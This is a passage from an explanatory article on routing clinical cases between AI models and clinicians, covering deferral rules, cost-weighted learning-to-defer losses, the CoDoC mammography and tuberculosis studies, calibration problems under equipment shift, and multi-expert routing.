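# Routing patient cases between AI models and clinicians: deferral rules, clinician availability and safety

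## What routing means in clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians information about a particular patient when they have to make a decision. Most of it advises on every case in the same way. Some systems also choose, for each case, whether an AI model decides it or passes it to a different model or a clinician. This choice is called routing, and a system defers when it passes a case on instead of deciding it.

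Suppose a patient who is short of breath has a chest X-ray at 3 a.m. in the emergency department of a small hospital. The only doctor on duty has been working since the afternoon, and no radiologist will arrive until 6:30 a.m. The hospital runs an AI model that scores chest X-rays for signs of disease.

In many hospitals, emergency physicians read the night's films themselves, without AI, and radiologists check them in the morning. Tranovich, Gooch and Dougherty reviewed three years of records (2012 to early 2015) from a West Virginia community hospital that worked this way. The radiologists disagreed with 1,044 of 16,111 readings. Agreement was 93.5% overall and 91.5% for chest films, but only 70.8% for children of six and under. Most of the disagreements changed nothing for the patient. About 20 led to a return visit, and two concerned a small collapsed lung that the night doctor had missed,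 without lasting harm in either case. This is one hospital, and earlier studies found agreement ranging from 52% to 99%, but the results give an idea of the performance an AI model has to improve on. The night doctors did reasonably well on common adult films and less well on unfamiliar ones.

Once the model has scored the film, the system around it can do one of five things:

1. Report the film alone. The result goes into the record and no clinician looks at the image.
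2. Pass it to a specialist model, for instance one that looks only for collapsed lungs. That model may answer or pass the film on again.
3. Pass it to a clinician without an AI opinion, so that the doctor on duty, or a radiologist on call at home, reads it cold.
4. Pass it to a clinician together with the AI's opinion.
5. Move it up the reading list and do nothing else.

Withholding an opinion that the system has already produced is meant to reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when one's own judgement or the evidence points elsewhere. Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, told Radiology Today that radiologists also make the opposite mistake of discounting correct AI findings.

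### Advice on every case, and changes to the queue

In ordinary decision support, the clinician sees advice on every case and decides every case. US law exempts some of this software from regulation as a medical device. One condition, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is that the software may inform or influence a health professional's decision but may not replace or direct their judgement. Showing a model's assessment with every chest film, whatever the score, is advice rather than routing. Routing begins when the score affects who reads the film or whether the reader sees the assessment.

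The exemption would not cover the 3 a.m. model in either role. Software that analyses a medical image remains a device, and the FDA also regulates software for time-critical decisions, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check the basis of a recommendation. The law firm AGG notes in *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator* that the FDA is especially concerned about automation bias when time is short.

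Rajpurkar and the physician-scientist Eric Topol have argued for routing cases rather than having AI advise on every one. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) summarised their editorial in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*. They say radiologists do not know when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves. Topol thought it too early to judge definitively whether AI helps doctors, but said that several recent studies of generative AI had not shown the expected gain from combining doctors and AI. The two propose three schemes for dividing the work instead. One of these, "case allocation", is a form of routing. The AI manages some cases entirely, a radiologist manages others, and they share the rest. AuntMinnie's *Informatics leaders propose AI model integration framework* lists three versions of case allocation, in which AI rules out normal cases,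 readers are allocated by risk, or readers are allocated by complexity. Rajpurkar and Topol argue for pilot programmes, which would still have to test the proposal.

Triage software changes the order of the reading queue, but this is not routing in the strict sense, because a clinician still decides every case. The FDA created a device category for such software in 2018, after an application from the company Viz.ai. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), the software notifies chosen clinicians that an urgent image is waiting. It may not remove a case from the reading queue, and the normal standard of care stays the default for every case. The FDA's product definition adds that the software provides no output from its image analysis beyond the triage and the notification. The risks the FDA lists include an alert for one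 patient delaying other patients' images, and an urgent image without an alert waiting too long. Moving the 3 a.m. film up the queue also helps the breathless patient before half past six only if someone on the notification list is awake.

The distinction also matters for how much scrutiny a system should get. The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), in its *Proposed Policy Positions*, wants the heaviest regulation for systems that act autonomously and describes support mediated by clinicians as generally lower risk. A routing system can do both within a few minutes, closing one film on its own and passing the next to the doctor. Its risk depends largely on the rule that decides which films the doctor sees.

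### Measuring the model and the whole system

A few measures recur throughout the research on routing, and an example helps explain them. Suppose a hospital collects 1,000 chest X-rays taken at night, of which 100 show disease that needs treatment. An AI model gives each X-ray a score between 0 and 1, and the hospital picks a cut-off above which the model classifies the X-ray as abnormal.

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
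|---|---|---|
| Model calls the film abnormal | 90 | 180 |
| Model calls the film normal | 10 | 720 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased films that the model catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The other 10% is the false negative rate. Specificity is the share of healthy films that the model correctly calls normal, here 720 of 900, or 80%, which leaves a false positive rate of 20%. The chance that a particular alarm is right also depends on how common disease is. Healthy films are so much more common here that only 90 of the 270 alarms, or one in three, point to real disease.

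Overall accuracy can mislead for the same reason. A reader who called all 1,000 films normal would be right on 90% of them and would miss every sick patient. The West Virginia figures have this weakness because Tranovich and colleagues could not establish how many films with serious disease the night doctors had read correctly. Sensitivity therefore cannot be calculated from the 93.5% agreement.

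Choosing a lower cut-off catches more disease but raises more false alarms, and the right balance depends on the task. Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) point out in *RAISE*, a proposal for safety checks around radiology AI, that breast cancer screening needs a different setting from the later assessment stage. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers all possible cut-offs in one number. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased film scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say two diseased films score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The diseased film scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one diseased and one healthy film, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

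Halving all five scores leaves the AUROC at 0.83, because AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the cases. Routing also depends on the values themselves, so the model needs to be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 films on which it is 95% confident, it should get about 95 right. If it gets only 85 right, a hospital that lets the model report alone at that confidence level will have 15 errors per 100 films instead of the 5 it planned for.

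If the system closes every film that the model calls normal and defers the rest to the night doctor, it defers 270 of 1,000 films. The deferral rate is 27%, and the remaining 73% is the coverage. Ten of the 730 closed films show disease, which is 1.4% of those films but a tenth of all the sick patients. If the doctor then recognises disease in 85 of the 90 diseased films that reach her, the system as a whole finds 85 of 100. Its sensitivity of 85% is lower than the model's 90% and the doctor's own 94%, because ten diseased films never reach her and she misreads five more. Had she read all 1,000 films equally well, she would have found about 94 of the 100, but she would have had to read 730 more films over the same stretch of nights.

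A routing system can find less disease than either the model or the doctor alone. It can also do better than both if the two tend to fail on different patients and the deferral rule (the formula or learned model that decides which cases to pass on) can tell those patients apart.

### From the reject option to learning to defer

The idea began with machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) derived the best possible recognition system for noisy characters, which could reject a character instead of naming it and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gave an optimum rule for rejecting and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Research that followed gave rejection a fixed penalty, whoever handled the case afterwards. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*,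 argued that the choice should depend on who decides next. If a model is poor at spotting melanomas without pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should answer even when it is uncertain. Their method, learning to defer, trains the deferral rule to account for the later decision-maker's strengths and errors. They proved that the older reject option is the special case in which that decision-maker does equally well on every example. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced the first consistent training loss for learning to defer. A training loss is the quantity that a model learns to make small, and a consistent one leads, with enough data and a flexible enough model, to the best possible division of cases between model and expert. Later researchers extended the loss to several experts, though according to *Mastering Multiple-Expert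 Routing* (2025) these versions can still miss a perfect division that the chosen type of model could express. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, allowed the expert's reliability to change during the day. Nearly all the doctors in these studies are simulated, including the synthetic experts in Mozannar and Sontag's chest X-ray tests and the radiologist in Mou and colleagues' work.

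### The path of a case through the system

A deployed system needs more than a deferral rule. Cardoso and colleagues describe most of the other parts in their design for hospital AI platforms, but their paper is a roadmap and does not report a trial.

The system first runs input checks on the 3 a.m. film. These test whether it is a chest X-ray, whether its resolution and exposure settings are within the range for which the hospital validated the model, and whether the image is sharp enough. If a breathless patient cannot hold still, the image may fail the sharpness check, and an immediate alert lets the technician repeat the film while the patient is still in the room.

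If the film passes, the model scores it and the system runs a second set of checks on the output. The system can estimate the model's uncertainty, compare the output with an independent model's, or test it against simple limits, such as a plausible range for a measured volume. If the output fails, Cardoso and colleagues would withhold it from clinicians and send the film to a person with an explanation of why the system deferred it.

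The deferral rule in the *RAISE* design is a fail-safe that hands the case to a clinician when the model's output falls short of a locally set threshold, on the assumption that the clinician will do better. Learning to defer also takes into account whether the clinician is more likely than the model to be right about the particular film. The two approaches lead to much the same decision when the clinician is a rested chest radiologist, but they can differ when it is an emergency doctor at the end of a long shift.

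After deferring a case, the system has to find someone to take it. Cardoso and colleagues want it to assign deferred cases automatically, by sub-specialty and availability, and to notify the person assigned. They warn that careless deferral delays care and adds to the staff's work. At 3 a.m. only the doctor on duty may be available, and the choice is then between having that doctor read the case now and waiting three and a half hours for a better reading.

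After the handover, the clinician decides, with or without seeing the AI's opinion, and the system logs what happened. The log should include the reason for every deferral, the deferral rate overall and for each reason, and the model's output next to the eventual diagnosis, so that the hospital notices when accuracy slips and can reset the cut-offs. Making that comparison for deferred films takes little extra work, because a clinician has already read them. Films that the AI reported alone have no second reading, so unless the hospital has clinicians re-read a sample of them, a missed collapsed lung is logged as a normal chest.

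## The rule that decides when to defer

The simplest deferral rule is a cut-off on the model's confidence. With a cut-off of 90%, for example, the model decides every case on which it is at least 90% confident and defers the rest to a clinician. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* tested a rule of this kind on chest X-rays, using a model that detects signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. Accuracy was 0.869 when the model read first and deferred uncertain cases to physicians, compared with 0.847 for the model alone and 0.808 for physicians alone. The model decided up to 79% of the cases. The confidence intervals for the combined approach and the model alone overlap heavily, so the improvement over the model alone may be small.

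Like the fail-safe in the *RAISE* design, a cut-off that defers every case below 90% confidence assumes that the clinician will do better. Suppose the model is 80% confident about each of two films at 3 a.m. One may show a broken rib, and the night doctor is right about such films 95% of the time. The other is of a small child, and she is right about such films 65% of the time. The cut-off sends her both. Her reading raises the chance of a correct answer by 15 points on the first film and lowers it by 15 points on the second, so the time she spends on them brings no average gain in accuracy. The same cut-off leaves the model to read a third film, on which it is 92% confident and she would be right 99% of the time.

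### Comparing the model with the clinician

The best rule compares two probabilities for each case, the chance that the model is right and the chance that the clinician is right. The system should defer when the clinician's chance is at least as high as the model's. In the notation of Mou and colleagues, the rule is

$$r^*(x) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ P(m = y \mid x) \ \ge \ \max_k P(y = k \mid x), \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

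Here $x$ is the information the system has about the case, $y$ is the true diagnosis and $m$ is the clinician's diagnosis. A value of 1 means defer. The right-hand side of the inequality is the probability of the most likely diagnosis, which is also the chance that the best possible model is right.

Each case goes to either the model or the clinician, and the chance of an error is the chance that whoever decides is wrong. Assigning each case to whichever is less likely to be wrong therefore minimizes the expected total number of errors. If the clinician has the same chance of being right on every case, the rule reduces to the older reject option.

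The clinician may know things that are missing from $x$, such as how the patient looks and breathes. This extra information is one reason a clinician can do better than even a perfect reader of the image. The system can decide when to defer without this information, but it needs an estimate of how often the clinician is right on cases with the same $x$.

### Adding the cost of errors and readings

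In a hospital, some errors are worse than others and a clinician's time is valuable. The rule above ignores both facts, but it can account for them by comparing expected losses instead of probabilities.

Suppose a missed finding costs 100 units, a clinician's reading costs 2, and the clinician misses a finding in 3% of cases of a certain kind. Deferring one of these cases costs 2 for the reading plus 3 for the expected misses, or 5 in total. The system should keep the case if the model's calibrated chance of a miss is 4%, because keeping it costs 4, and defer it if the chance is 8%, because keeping it costs 8. The last two rows of the table change one assumption at a time.

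| Model's chance of a miss | Clinician's chance of a miss | Price of a reading | Cost of keeping | Cost of deferring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3% | 2 | 4 | 5 | Keep |
| 8% | 3% | 2 | 8 | 5 | Defer |
| 8% | 7% | 2 | 8 | 9 | Keep |
| 8% | 3% | 6 | 8 | 9 | Keep |

In general, if a miss costs $C$, a reading costs $c$, and the chances of a miss are $q_M$ for the model and $q_H$ for the clinician, the system should defer when

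$$q_M - q_H \ \ge \ c / C.$$

In the example $c/C$ is 0.02, so a reading is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of a miss by at least two percentage points. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) likewise use separate penalties for the expert's errors and for the consultation itself. The penalty for a reading, $c$, is constant here, although it really rises when other patients are waiting.

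The rule needs a separate loss for false alarms. Suppose the model calls a film abnormal, and a false alarm counts as a loss of 5 units because it leads to an unnecessary scan. Even a 30% chance of a false alarm is then an expected loss of only 1.5 units, which is less than the 2 units for a clinician's reading, so the system would report the abnormality without a clinician. A hospital that finds this unacceptable has probably left something out of the 5 units, such as the patient's fright or the queue for the scanner.

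Whether deferral is worthwhile can depend on the costs assigned to missed events and human reviews. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), a study of environmental monitoring, deferral had a lower total cost than full automation only once the cost of a missed event reached somewhere between 5 and 10 times that of a human review. No formula gives this ratio for medicine, so someone has to judge how many clinician readings are justified to avoid missing one collapsed lung.

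### How a system learns the rule

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the system has to learn from past cases. Each training case consists of the information $x$, the true diagnosis $y$ and the diagnosis $m$ that the clinician gave. There are two things to learn, a classifier $h$ that makes a diagnosis and a rejector $r$ that decides whether to defer. Mozannar and Sontag combine them in one loss:

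$$L(h, r) = E\big[\,(1 - r(x))\cdot 1[h(x) \ne y] \;+\; r(x)\cdot 1[m \ne y]\,\big].$$

$1[\ldots]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 when it is false. When the system keeps a case, $r(x)$ is 0, so the second half disappears and the loss counts the classifier's error. When the system defers, only the clinician's error counts, so the loss is the error rate of the whole system.

The error rate is a natural target, but a computer cannot minimise it in the usual way. Neural networks learn by making small changes to their parameters in whichever direction reduces the loss. The error rate changes only when a decision flips, so a small change to the parameters normally has no effect on it and doesn't show which direction would reduce it. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* describes direct minimisation as computationally intractable for most types of model. Researchers therefore minimise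 a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, whose minimum leads to the same decisions as minimising the error rate would.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. With $K$ diagnoses, the network produces $K + 1$ scores, one for each diagnosis and one for deferring, written $g_\perp$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If $s_y$ is the share of the true diagnosis and $s_\perp$ the share of deferring, the loss on one case is

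$$-\log s_y \;-\; 1[m = y]\,\log s_\perp.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it shrinks as the share of the true diagnosis grows. The second term applies only when the clinician was right, and it shrinks as the share of "defer" grows. For example, a film that shows a collapsed lung might get shares of 0.5 for "collapsed lung", 0.2 for "normal" and 0.3 for "defer". If the clinician missed the collapse, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69, and training raises the share of "collapsed lung" at the expense of the other two. If the clinician saw it, the loss also includes −log 0.3, or about 1.20, and training raises the share of "defer".

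Over many similar cases, these pushes balance out. Suppose that 70% of films of a certain kind show a collapsed lung, 30% are normal, and the clinician is right about 80% of them. The loss is then lowest when the shares are 0.39 for "collapsed lung", 0.17 for "normal" and 0.44 for "defer". These are the three percentages divided by 1.8, which is one plus the clinician's accuracy. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system defers. The optimal rule does the same, because the clinician is right 80% of the time and the model's best answer would be right 70% of the time.

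The general version of the surrogate accounts for unequal costs by weighting each option. An option's weight is the cost of the worst option on that case minus the option's own cost. With the costs from the example above, if the clinician reads a diseased film correctly, answering "abnormal" costs 0, "normal" costs 100 and deferring costs 2, so the weights are 100, 0 and 98. If the clinician misses the disease, deferring costs 102 and its weight falls to 0.

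One known weakness of the surrogate is that when the clinician is right, the correct diagnosis and "defer" compete for the same total probability, which can leave the classifier undertrained. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) reports that with several experts this can happen even when the additional experts are redundant, and proposes a surrogate that separates diagnosis from deferral. Mozannar and Sontag offered a weight that shifts the classifier's training towards cases the clinician gets wrong, but any weight other than 1 loses the guarantee of reaching the best rule.

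The other weakness is that the method can estimate the clinician's accuracy at more than 100%. The estimate is the share given to "defer" divided by the remainder, which in the example gives the right figure (0.44 / 0.56 is about 0.8). But nothing in the method keeps that share below one half, and above one half the estimate exceeds 100%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained such a system on a standard set of small photographs with a simulated expert, and the estimate exceeded 100% on 39.4% of the test images. Their alternative turns each score into a separate yes-or-no question, which keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%. The average gap between estimated and actual accuracy was 3.0 percentage points with this method, compared with 7.6 for the original, even with the original's estimates capped at 100%. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues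 (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, later showed that the problem came from the symmetric form of the loss rather than from softmax, and that an asymmetric version fixed it.

An impossible estimate can still lead to the right decision under the basic rule, because that rule uses only the order of the scores. It is a bigger problem for a hospital that wants to apply its own costs afterwards. Calculating the 5-unit cost of deferral in the example requires knowing that the clinician misses 3% of such cases and not, say, 7%.

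### Joint training or a fixed model

Training the classifier and the rejector together (one-stage training) lets the classifier specialise. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between sick and healthy. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither. With joint training, the classifier can fit the smaller group while the rejector sends the larger one to the expert. The advantage should be greatest when the model is simple or there is little data, since a very flexible model with enough data could fit both groups anyway.

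Hospitals often cannot retrain the AI model, because a commercial product usually arrives as a finished device and its licence or regulatory clearance may forbid changes. Two-stage training keeps the model fixed and trains only the deferral rule. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) shows that surrogate losses for two-stage training can also have strong consistency guarantees. However, these guarantees do not show which method works best on a modest dataset. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested methods with a fixed model and real radiologists' readings. They got better results from a small network that directly predicts whether each reader will be right than from a formal surrogate loss.

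A hospital can also refit a two-stage rule when its clinicians change, without changing the device. But the device keeps its weaknesses, and if the device and the clinicians do poorly on the same patients, no deferral rule can help.

### CoDoC

The best-known medical system of this kind is CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). A team from Google, DeepMind and other institutions described it in a 2022 preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues), and *Nature Medicine* published the study in July 2023. CoDoC is an add-on to a locked diagnostic model. To train it, a hospital needs the model's confidence score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the true answer from a biopsy or other follow-up for each past case. It uses no images. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* says a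 few hundred cases are typically enough.

The method works as follows:

1. The hospital fixes the model's operating point, the score above which the model calls a case positive.
2. CoDoC splits the past cases by whether disease was present and whether the clinician reported it, and estimates how the model's scores are distributed in each group.
3. From these distributions it calculates, for every possible score, whether the clinician or the model has done better on cases with that score. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the balance between sensitivity and specificity.
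4. It defers new cases whose scores fall where the clinician has the advantage.

Step 2 includes smoothing, which matters when there are few cases of disease. A simpler approach searches for the two cut-offs between which deferral works best on past cases. Christian Leibig and colleagues at the company Vara tested AI with radiologists this way on German screening mammograms and found that the combination could safely cut the workload by as much as 70%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*. But with few past cases, many pairs of cut-offs look equally good, and some of them do badly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues found that the two approaches gave nearly identical results on large datasets and that smoothing did better on a small one.

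The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women at two English screening centres, taken between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In Britain two readers look at each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements, which is a demanding standard for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
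| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC deferring to one reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC deferring to double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The main result is in the second-last row. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading, with no loss in cancers found, and 66% less work for clinicians, as readings fell from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. The specificities in the preprint imply a somewhat smaller drop in false positives of about a fifth, from 3.9% to 3.1% of healthy women. The number of women called back for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000.

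They also say that CoDoC with a single reader beats double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. This claim needs qualifying because, although specificity was slightly higher (96.5% against 96.1%), sensitivity was lower (64.4% against 67.6%), which means roughly 13 more of the 414 cancers were missed.

On a dataset from New York University, with a different diagnostic model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% with 53% fewer readings. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so one more missed cancer would have lowered sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

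The tuberculosis results are weaker but perhaps more useful. The researchers used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, and added CoDoC to five commercial AI products. It improved specificity for three of them, by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but did not help the two strongest. To find out why, the researchers trained the deferral rule on the test cases themselves and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores in which to defer. Even then, deferring gained almost nothing. This shows that the confidence score could not identify the cases on which radiologists were better, but a rule with access to the image might still find some. A hospital can run the same check on its own past cases before it buys a deferral system.

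CoDoC also worked with a new population and new readers. When the team applied the diagnostic model from the British test to an American population that was not in its training data, the model's accuracy fell. A deferral rule tuned on local cases still beat both the model and the local readers, with 55% fewer readings. In the British data, CoDoC improved sensitivity, specificity or both for every individual reader, including those whose readings were not used in training.

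All of this evidence is retrospective. The study matched each AI score to a reading that a clinician had already made during ordinary work. No radiologist read a queue from which CoDoC had removed the cases it kept, and accuracy on such a queue could differ. DeepMind called the work theoretical and the clinical workflows hypothetical, and released the code for others to build on. Dvijotham and colleagues wrote that prospective studies would have to confirm the benefit, and there is little sign of any so far. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review from November, still describes CoDoC by its results in detecting breast cancer and tuberculosis. *MPD²-Router* (2026), a newer system for glaucoma, cites it as evidence that deferral can improve accuracy and reduce workload in screening.

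### Treatment decisions that unfold over time

Deferral can also apply to treatment. *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) includes it in a system that chooses antibiotics for urinary tract infections. Choosing an antibiotic is a single decision, and laboratory tests later show which drugs would have worked. But treating diabetes or HIV takes a series of decisions, and a choice that looks harmless today may leave the patient worse off in a year. A rule that compares the model and the clinician only on the next decision can therefore defer too late.

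*Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2021) describes a system that compares deferring now with letting the model act now and perhaps deferring at the next step. The system estimates the patient's long-term outcome in both cases and subtracts a penalty for deferring. It defers if the probability that deferring now is better exceeds a safety threshold. On records of HIV patients, the method scored 14.8 on the study's outcome scale while deferring 34% of the time. The treatment policy that stood in for the expert scored 14.1, and the model's policy scored 5.8. Two earlier methods based only on the immediate decision scored below 4, worse than never deferring. These scores are estimates from past data, and the study did not use the method to treat patients.

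### When the probabilities are wrong

Every version of the rule needs a well-calibrated model. Suppose the model estimates a 4% chance of a miss when the real chance is 20%. In the earlier cost example, the system keeps the case because 4 is less than 5, even though the true expected cost is 20 and it should have deferred.

Overconfidence can occur even on familiar data. In *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2021) trained 50 networks on the same task and used their disagreement to measure uncertainty. When the task was to detect other illnesses from hospital records, all 50 networks agreed on 86% of patients and were often all wrong. A cut-off on disagreement could therefore defer at most 14% of patients. It raised the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are right, only from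 0.70 to 0.73. A second network that learned when to defer from all 50 outputs reached 0.82 on the patients it kept, but it deferred 49% of them.

Learned rules can fail in other ways. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compared two of them with five measures of uncertainty on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. Good deferral should make the model more accurate on the images it keeps. With the learned rules, accuracy rose at first, then fell once they deferred more than about 15% or 40% of images, depending on the rule. Small changes to the cost setting caused large jumps in the deferral rate. One rule had learned to defer mostly images with glaucoma, whether or not the model would have classified them correctly. Most of the uncertainty measures did better, but accuracy fell with one common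 measure as deferral increased.

The training losses in this comparison included no clinicians' readings, so the rules could learn to predict the model's errors but not where a clinician would do better. The results are limited evidence about learning to defer in the full sense, which requires both, but they suggest that a simple uncertainty measure is a sensible baseline for learned rules.

New equipment is a harder test. Wundram and Baumgartner also tried photographs from a camera that was absent from the training data, but none of the models classified them acceptably, so there was no point in testing deferral. Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, measured how new equipment and laboratories affected the calibration of 15 AI models that classify white blood cells. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was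 0.4 percentage points on images from the original source and 35 points on three datasets from other laboratories and equipment, where nearly all of the gap was overconfidence.

The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's confidence scores by a single factor. A factor fitted on the original images reduced the gap only from 35 points to 32, while one fitted on labelled images from the new source reduced it to 7. A model that looks perfectly calibrated in the manufacturer's tests may therefore need recalibrating for each scanner, using local cases with known answers. Some newer methods need less local recalibration. *CARD* (2026), a method for marking out organs and tissue in MRI scans, improved calibration across scanners and manufacturers, but it changes how the model produces its confidence scores. A hospital may be unable to make that change on a locked device.

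Raising the confidence cut-off makes the system defer more cases, but this does not solve the problem if the model is confident in its errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that analyse satellite images under conditions such as added cloud and blur. For just under 10% of test images, the model's internal representation changed a great deal but the model still made confident errors, which deferring the least confident cases could not catch. The same could happen with medical images, since the mechanism is not specific to satellite images.

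An alternative is to check separately whether a case resembles the training data. The environmental study, *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, used such a check when it moved its model to ten new sites. The model's error rates there ranged from 34% to 83%, and the check flagged every day at every site, so all cases went to human review. With a perfect reviewer, this had the lowest cost of the options at eight of the ten sites. A rule that used confidence alone deferred only 8% to 36% of cases and never had the lowest cost. The check detected that the new data differed from the training data, but it could not identify which cases the model would get right. The equivalent in a hospital would be a new scanner causing every night film to go to the doctor on duty until someone recalibrates the system.

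Language models also make deferral harder because they do not produce one obvious confidence score. A system can use the probabilities of the generated words, prompt the model to state a percentage, or generate several answers and measure how often they agree, but none of these is necessarily the chance that a diagnosis is right. In one system described in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, a language model decides whether to defer and writes down the main reasons for and against the diagnosis. The reasons may help the clinician, but they do not make the decision to defer better calibrated.

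*CARE* (2026) offers indirect evidence on how well such thresholds transfer to new settings. It describes a safety layer for medical summaries written by language models, which uses thresholds intended to limit omissions. Its mathematical guarantee holds only if new documents resemble those used to set the threshold. When the researchers moved thresholds between datasets, the violation rate stayed within the 15% limit in 19 of 20 tests and reached 15.5% in the other. This was mainly because the original thresholds were very cautious, and that caution may create unnecessary work at the new site. *CARE* recommends recalibration whenever the setting changes. A hospital whose supplier replaces the underlying language model faces much the same problem, because the old thresholds were based on a different model's scores.

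## Choosing the recipient: another model, a clinician, or a clinician with AI advice

When several recipients are available, the system has to decide who should receive a case as well as whether to pass it on. At 3 a.m. the only alternative to the model may be one tired doctor. During the day, the same chest X-ray could go to a chest radiologist, a general radiologist or a second AI model, and either radiologist could read it with or without the first model's opinion.

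### One score for each recipient

The rule for two parties extends easily to several. The system estimates, for the case at hand, how likely each possible recipient is to be right, and the highest estimate wins. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, give this as the optimal rule when the aim is to make as few errors as possible. If the model is recipient 0 and the others are recipients 1 to $J$, the rule is

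$$r^*(x) = \arg\max_{j \in \{0, \dots, J\}} P(m_j = y \mid x),$$

where $m_j$ is the diagnosis that recipient $j$ would give and "arg max" picks the recipient with the largest probability.

Training is much the same, except that the network has a "defer" score for each recipient instead of a single one, and on each training case the loss pushes up the score of every recipient that got the case right. The costs of errors and readings carry over from the two-party rule. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) sets them separately for each expert, so a case can go to a general radiologist even when a chest radiologist is slightly more accurate, because the chest radiologist's time costs more.

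Getting the data is the harder part, because the rule requires readings from every recipient on cases with known answers, preferably the same cases. Ordinary work rarely produces these readings because most films get only one.

Training can also produce a system that sends nearly everything to one expert, a failure called routing collapse. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) divides a single scan among several experts, pixel by pixel, to mark out organs or diseased tissue. It guards against routing collapse by adding a penalty for using the experts unevenly. The penalty spreads the work but does not account for how many cases a clinician can handle in an hour.

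### Shared blind spots

A recipient's overall accuracy can be a poor guide to how useful a second opinion will be. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with numbers. Suppose reader A is wrong on 20% of films, and reader B is wrong on 10% of the films A gets right and 60% of the films A gets wrong. B's overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2, the same as A's.

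B is right on 80% of all films but on only 40% of the films A gets wrong. Even a perfect rule, which always chose whichever reader was right, would therefore get only 88% of films right with this pair. If A's and B's mistakes were unrelated, B would be right on 80% of the films A gets wrong, and the same rule would get 96% of films right.

The most useful thing to know about a possible recipient is its accuracy on the cases the first model gets wrong. In principle the highest-score rule accounts for this, because a recipient who does badly on a certain kind of film gets a low score for that kind. But the scores come from limited data and may reflect little more than the recipient's average accuracy.

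Blind spots are likely to overlap when two models learned from the same collection of images, or when everyone is looking at the same blurred film. A recipient with different information, such as a clinician who can see the patient, is more useful. *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts* (2021) lets the system send a case to a committee of such experts and combine their answers, but a majority vote can't correct an error that every member makes, such as missing the same small collapsed lung.

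### Passing a case to another model

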